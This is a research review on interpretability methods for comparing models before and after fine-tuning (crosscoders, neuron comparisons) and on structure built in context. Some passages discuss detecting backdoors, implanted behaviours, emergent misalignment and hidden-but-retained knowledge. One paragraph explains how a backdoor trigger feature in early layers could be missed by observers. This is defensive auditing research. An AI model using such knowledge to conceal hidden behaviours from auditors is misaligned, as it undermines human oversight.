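A crosscoder fitted to a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it should reveal what the chat training added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They classified a feature as chat-only if its vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its vector for the chat model. A crosscoder with the original sparsity penalty produced 3,176 such features, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

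The penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways, one of which is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat activations and one of length 0.3 to the base activations, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. Reconstructing a length *r* of the base contribution gives a loss of (0.3 − *r*)² + 0.6*r*, which is smallest at *r* = 0. The chat vector shrinks only to 0.7, so the ratio is 1, and the feature appears new even though the base model already had it.

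The other problem is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared feature into separate ones for the two models. If the feature has a value of 1 and a vector of length 1 in each model, the penalty for keeping it whole is 1 + 1 = 2, in units of λ. The penalty for splitting it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature is also 2, so the loss doesn't favor the correct description, a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

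To catch both errors, they found the multiple of a feature's contribution to the chat activations that best fitted the base activations, then the multiple that best fitted the chat activations, and divided the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They calculated this ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a decoupled feature would show up, and for its reconstruction error, where a shrunken one would.

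The remedy was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. This limit doesn't push vectors towards zero, and a split feature uses two of the allowed places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed the test. They included one for false statements by the user, several for different reasons to refuse a request, and one for questions about personal experience, which responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?"

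Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 features with the highest ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, features with higher ratios did no better than those with lower ones.

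Even so, the crosscoders' features missed a large part of the change. Using all the features of either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

### Making room for differences

BatchTopK reduces false new features, but it doesn't remove the bias towards shared ones. A feature with a value of 1 and vectors of length 1 in both models removes a squared error of 1 from each reconstruction, or 2 in total. A feature in only one model removes 1, so it has to occur twice as often to be as useful to learn. It is also less likely to stay active, because BatchTopK ranks features by *z*ᵢ(‖*u*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖), which is 2 for the shared feature and 1 for the exclusive one.

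Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026) addressed this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving some features for each model. Their method fixes a reserved feature's vector in the other model at zero, so the feature isn't selected for how well it describes both models. On artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them present in only one of two simulated models, this design recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the features. It also produced more false positives. Some were shared features in reserved places, and others matched no real feature.

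They then compared two models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The reserved features included several in Qwen for Chinese government narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and strengthening them changed the models' answers accordingly. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese features.

The decoder-norm ratio can't confirm that reserved features are exclusive to one model, because their ratio is 0 or 1 by construction. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fitted a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each feature's direction, and had a language model judge whether steering had the same effect in both. The reserved features were harder to transfer than the standard crosscoder's most exclusive ones. This is useful evidence about separately trained models, but a network changes far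 less during fine-tuning. Choosing the number of reserved features also requires guessing how much has changed, and training the crosscoder may fill those places even when little has.

Small changes are the subject of *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that earlier remedies, including reserved features, fail in practice after narrow fine-tuning, where the change is slight and rare but can have a large effect on behaviour. If fine-tuning shifts an activation of length 10 by 0.1, the shift accounts for 0.01% of the squared length, and a crosscoder loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Their method adds a second loss for the difference between the two activations,

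‖(*h*₂ − *h*₁) − Σ *z*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)‖²,

where the sum leaves out the 20% of features designated as shared. The shift of 0.1 is now the whole of what the features have to explain.

The choice of text matters as well. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. This supplies text on which the two are likely to differ, even if nobody knows what the fine-tuning was for. (Their training data normally included the fine-tuning text too, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.)

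They tested the method on ten models with implanted behaviours, such as believing false facts, hinting at a secret word, and showing a preference learned from seemingly unrelated strings of numbers. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the highest ratios. In every setting, they found features that changed the implanted behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as methods that use no dictionary.

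*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple comparisons are enough to discover them and infer the subject of the training. This limits the case for crosscoders here. However, a constant bias is the easiest kind of change to find by averaging. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 1 to every activation, the average difference has length 1. A feature of the same strength that occurs on one token in 10,000 moves the average by only 0.0001. Success with narrow fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that simple comparisons would work after broader training that adds many rare features.

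### Old neurons in fine-tuned models

Neurons provide a fixed coordinate system for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. The fine-tuned models had emergent misalignment, preferences learned from unrelated data, or backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the prompt). They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, so a change can be detected even when it reuses existing functions.

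Their conclusion fits earlier research, which found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms and leaves the weights close to their starting values, but Minder and colleagues wrote in their crosscoder paper that conclusive evidence was still lacking. The neuron result and a crosscoder's finding of hundreds of chat-only features can both be right. Suppose one neuron writes (1, 0) to the residual stream and another writes (0, 1), and fine-tuning makes both active whenever a prompt contains a trigger. Each neuron keeps its old output, but together they write along the diagonal, where nothing was stored before.

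Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. A feature that is inactive after such training may therefore still be available to the model under other conditions.

### New directions, new uses and greater strength

Much of the disagreement about fine-tuning depends on what counts as a new feature. In a layer with atoms along its two axes, four changes would have the following effects if the crosscoder finds the simplest correct description.

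| Change | With the old dictionary | Crosscoder ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A feature appears along the diagonal | Both old atoms are active, or half the squared length is missing | 1 |
| An old direction becomes active on new inputs | One old atom is active on new inputs, with no residual | 1, for a separate feature covering the new inputs |
| An old feature becomes three times as strong | One old atom has larger values, with no residual | 0.75 |
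| An old feature turns from an axis to the diagonal | Both old atoms are active, or half the squared length is missing | 0.5 |

Minder and colleagues regard the limitation in the second row as an open problem. On the new inputs, only the chat model is active along the old direction, so a crosscoder needs a feature with a base vector of zero. Their scaling test would classify this feature as specific to the chat model, although the direction is old and only the activity is new. A change in strength can also mislead, because an old feature that becomes five times as strong meets their cutoff for chat-only features.

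Only the two columns together separate all four cases. Another simple check is to compare each apparently new feature's vector with the directions already in use before training. A close match suggests an old direction with a new use. In a large model with overlapping features, though, a partial match would be hard to interpret.

If a feature is a property of the input, a new direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new feature. A feature whose direction has turned may still represent the same property. An old direction that becomes active on new inputs may represent a property the network did not compute before, as when the "iy" neuron came to respond to "do it yourself". A change in strength alone adds no property, but it may change what the model does by pushing a later computation past a threshold.

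Adding a recovered direction to the base model can help to locate what fine-tuning changed. Kassem and colleagues added each direction to both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Earlier work had found directions for emergent misalignment that exist in both models but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. If the added direction produces the behaviour in the base model, the later layers were already able to respond to it, and fine-tuning has probably changed when it is active. If it has no effect there, fine-tuning must also have changed how later layers use it.

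A backdoor could combine reused and new features. The behaviour it sets off may depend on a direction the base model already used, while recognizing the trigger may require detecting a combination of words that the base model had no reason to represent. An observer who examined only the layers near the output would find the reused direction but could miss a new feature in the earlier layers.

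## Whether features built from the prompt can be detected

When training adds a feature, an observer can compare the network before and after. A language model can also rearrange its features while processing a single prompt, without changing its weights. There is then only one network to examine, and the new arrangement lasts only as long as the prompt.

### New activations from frozen weights

Training fixes how a transformer's weights combine vectors, but its activations also depend on the prompt, which determines the vectors being combined. Suppose the words "apple", "bird" and "car" start along three perpendicular axes, and an attention head adds half of each word's vector to the word that follows it. An "apple" that follows "bird" then has the activation (1, 0.5, 0), and one that follows "car" has (1, 0, 0.5). If a prompt alternates between "apple" and "bird", their activations are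 (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0), which are 0.71 apart, half their original distance. Researchers call a model's adaptation to its prompt "in-context learning".

### Words on a grid

In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can come to follow a structure that exists only in the prompt. They placed 16 familiar, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited by a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours, without mentioning the grid. Llama-3.1-8B then had to predict the next word. Other versions of the task used rings and hexagonal grids.

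For each word *i*, Park and colleagues averaged its activations over the latest 50 tokens to get a vector *h*ᵢ. They then calculated the Dirichlet energy,

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²,

where *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a ring and their activations lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the order around the square matches the ring, the four links contribute 1 each, for a total of 4. If two adjacent words trade places, two of the links become diagonals and the total rises to 6. The energy would also be zero if every word had the same activation, but plots of the activations ruled that out.

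As the prompt grew towards 1,400 tokens, the grid appeared in the top two principal components of a late layer. Earlier layers stayed closer to the words' usual meanings. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The probability that Llama gave to valid next words rose slowly at first and then steeply, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the steep rise. Larger graphs needed longer prompts.

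Park and colleagues also tested whether the plane of the grid affects the output. They moved the last word's activation within the plane to the average position of another word. Llama's most likely next word was then a valid neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed nothing and 16% when they used a random vector. Using a third component raised the figure to 68%. This is good evidence that the model uses something in that plane, though not that it uses the whole layout of the grid.

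Words' usual meanings can compete with the structure set up in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a new ring, the first two components still showed the calendar circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Llama's predictions followed the calendar at first, then switched to the new order.

An activation can hold both rings because their orders can be uncorrelated. Suppose the new ring links each day to the day two later, giving the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. A day at angle θ on the calendar circle is at angle 4θ on the new ring, and the activation can be (cos θ, sin θ, cos 4θ, sin 4θ). Averaged over the seven days, the product of either of the first two coordinates with either of the last two is zero. An observer who already knew the weekday plane and looked only there would see the calendar order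 unchanged and would not detect the new one.

### Copying neighbours as an explanation

Park and colleagues suggested that the model searches for the graph's structure by a process like energy minimization. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the one after it, and induction heads use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If "bird" once followed "apple" in a random walk on the graph, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid step.

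Experiments that disabled attention heads in Llama support this account of the predictions. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Disabling 32 other heads left it at about 0.85. The grid remained visible without the induction heads but not without the previous-token heads, so a visible grid does not guarantee good predictions.

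Copying can also produce the geometry. Suppose the words on a ring start with perpendicular unit vectors *e*ᵢ, and copying adds the average of each word's neighbours:

*m*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + ½(*e*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ₊₁).

Before copying, the squared distance between any two words is 2. Afterwards, if the ring has at least six words, it is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for words farther apart. Copying multiplies a wave of frequency ω around the ring by 1 + cos ω, so it amplifies slow waves the most. Plotting the two slowest waves against each other gives the ring. Arditi got the same kind of result on the four-by-four grid by mixing random vectors once.

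This calculation assumes that copied words keep their original directions, but real attention heads transform what they copy. Two neighbours on a square grid never have a neighbour in common, so if the heads moved copied words into completely separate directions, copying would not bring neighbouring words closer together. Arditi also acknowledges that copying is active from the start of the prompt, so it doesn't explain why the grid appears late.

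In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They interleaved walks over a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two structures in perpendicular subspaces. They reason that local copying would have produced one blended structure, but copying can also produce two separate ones. For example, seven words can form two rings, one linking each word to the next and the other linking each word to the word two places on. Adding the average of a word's four neighbours to its own representation multiplies the slowest waves of the first ring by 1.20, those of the second by 0.86, and the remaining waves by 0.44. The first ring would therefore appear in the first two components and the second ring in the next two. Their version of the energy measure also rose with context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although lower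 values indicate a better match to the graph.

The interventions by Kowalyshyn and colleagues are more informative. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Replacing the final activation with one from a grid prompt also raised the probability of grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence against copying, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt. They conclude that copying and a representation of the wider structure operate together.

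### Using the new arrangement

A model that had learned the grid as a map should be able to use it for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the geometry in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models and tested whether the models could use it. The models reliably predicted the next word when they could continue the walk directly, but did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came a few formatting tokens later, although the geometry was just as clear.

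In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk first, then examples of a rule such as "go two squares down". On the four-by-four grid, the models reached about 40% accuracy. Even that may overstate their use of the grid. The rule pairs up all 16 words, and the examples covered six of the eight pairs. That left four words, including the one in the question, so guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule but not apply it to a grid they had inferred.

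Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert". Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better on lines of words but failed on grids, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) argues that worked examples can make models use the structure. Its examples all have the same graph, but each assigns the words to different places.

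Other tasks need more than simple copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built prompts from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as *bca* and *cba*. The token after *c* depends on the current chunk, so a model that copied the successor of any earlier *c* would often be wrong. In Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads learned during the prompt to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk.

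A linear readout from other heads could classify with over 90% accuracy whether a chunk was of the same kind as the one before it. When one of these heads was disabled, an induction head in the next layer still attended to earlier successors, but mostly stopped attending to those from the right chunks. The model therefore uses information about categories that exist only in the prompt. However, the comparison "same kind as before" could be a permanent feature that applies to new categories in every prompt.

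Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case in which the prompt might only select a value of an existing feature. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, and its activations lay on curved surfaces indexed by the mean and the spread. To shift the mean from 300 to 500, they moved activations halfway along a straight line towards those for a mean of 700, but this made the predictions too spread out. Moving activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

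This is causal evidence that the shape matters. But the surface is the same for every list of numbers, and each prompt only selects a point on it. A dictionary fitted in advance could therefore cover the surface, though with the usual difficulties of curved features. The word grid is harder because its arrangement changes from prompt to prompt.

### Tags that exist only in one prompt

A prompt can also require binding, which means keeping track of which properties belong together. "A green square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a green circle" contain the same four properties, so a plain sum of their features would be the same for both.

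Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model gives both members of a pair a shared tag, or binding ID. The activation for the country in pair *k* is then approximately

*f*(country) + *b*(*k*),

and the activation for the person has a corresponding tag. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

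To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags without changing the countries. The results for the language model LLaMA 30B fit the prediction.

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
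|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Using random vectors instead of the tag differences left accuracy at 97% or above. Moving the activations to different positions in the prompt also changed the answers very little, so the tags do not just record position. Feng and Steinhardt found that the tags occupy a continuous subspace, in which nearby tags are harder for the model to tell apart. Models also have other ways of binding items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that they combine three mechanisms to retrieve the right item, and that the order-based mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

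In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) conjecture about why a dictionary might miss such tags. An ordinary feature keeps the same meaning across prompts, so its direction recurs whenever that meaning does. But a tag only has to match its partner and differ from the other tags, so a model could in principle choose effectively random tags each time. Dictionary learning would then have no recurring direction to find.

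Feng and Steinhardt's results suggest that the actual tags are easier to detect than random ones would be. Averaging over many prompts would have removed random tags, but it produced differences that worked in new prompts and even transferred between tasks. A dictionary might therefore have atoms for "first pair" and "second pair". Those labels could be correct, but they would not include the fact that Bob lives in Thailand. An observer has to compare Bob's activation with Thailand's to recover that fact, and an autoencoder describes only one token at a time. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens, which might reveal such relations.

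### Dictionaries that take earlier tokens into account

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to an assumption in the training of sparse autoencoders. The loss for a passage is a sum over its tokens,

Σ (‖*h*ₜ − *Dz*ₜ‖² + λ*R*(*z*ₜ)),

where *R* is the sparsity penalty. Minimizing a sum of penalties is equivalent to maximizing a product of probabilities, each proportional to exp(−λ*R*(*z*ₜ)). A product of this form treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token. It also assumes the same distribution of active features at the start of a passage as at the end.

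Activations in real models do not behave this way. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a passage, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. For comparison, 500 random vectors would account for about 22% of the variance of unrelated data in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B.

The assumption is only a preference, so similar activations can still receive similar features, and a wrong preference does little harm when only one description fits the data well. A strict limit on active atoms is more restrictive. If the limit is 30 and a token late in the passage needs 60, the dictionary can't fully represent that token.

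Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the code for each activation into two parts:

*h*ₜ ≈ *D*(*p*ₜ + *n*ₜ).

An attention layer builds the predictable part, *p*ₜ, as a weighted average of the codes for earlier tokens. The novel part, *n*ₜ, is a sparse code for whatever remains. On web text, the method reconstructed activations as accurately as the best ordinary autoencoder in the comparison. In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed between events, while ordinary autoencoders mostly grouped tokens by word.

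Lubana and colleagues also applied the method to Park and colleagues' nine-word task. The predictable part showed the grid clearly, while the ordinary autoencoders and the novel part showed it only partially. "Novel" means new at this token, so the novel part is the wrong part to search for structure built from the prompt.

The method might show a clearer grid than the model has, because the predictable part is an average of earlier tokens, and averaging nearby tokens on a random walk can create a grid even from random vectors. An intervention provides better evidence. Replacing the predictable part of the last token's code with that of another word changed the predictions to match the graph for four of the nine words, while the other codes allowed no such edits. The method also has trouble in deep layers, where the novel part tends to dominate during training.

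*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla et al., 2025) keeps the usual sparse code but encourages some features to stay active across neighbouring tokens. This suits a property that lasts for a whole passage, such as its subject. It seems less suited to binding, where a tag has to change from one pair to the next, or to the grid, which depends on relations among many words rather than on one lasting property.

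### Whether old directions are only recombined

If frozen weights can only recombine directions that the model already had, a fixed dictionary can rebuild the activations. This may well be the case for the word grid, but it doesn't explain how anyone would notice the grid. Under simple copying, an "apple" that follows "bird" has the activation "apple" plus half of "bird". A dictionary fitted beforehand could describe it with two correctly labelled atoms and no residual. The same would hold for every token in the walk, yet no atom would represent the grid, which appears only when an observer averages many tokens and compares the averages.

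The arrangement is more than a by-product if the model uses it as a unit. To test this, researchers could withhold one link of the grid, so that "apple" and "bird" are neighbours but never appear next to each other in the prompt. An induction circuit that recalls pairs could not recall this one. If the model still gave "bird" a higher probability after "apple" than equally common words farther away on the grid, it would be using more than recalled pairs. Removing the graph's subspace should then eliminate the difference in probability, while removing an equal number of unrelated dimensions should not. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* makes a similar comparison between subspaces.

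Even this result would be compatible with a permanent set of grid coordinates to which the model assigns new words. Repeating the experiment with the words rearranged would help to test this. If the same plane carried every grid, the coordinates would be old and only the assignment of words would be new. If the plane changed with the words, researchers could measure the effect of each old atom in ordinary text and add these effects to predict what happens when they move a word across the grid. Success would support recombination. Failure would count against it if a direction fitted within the prompt succeeded, including on the withheld links. The comparison would also need a control on ordinary text, where the effects of familiar atoms do not always add up either.
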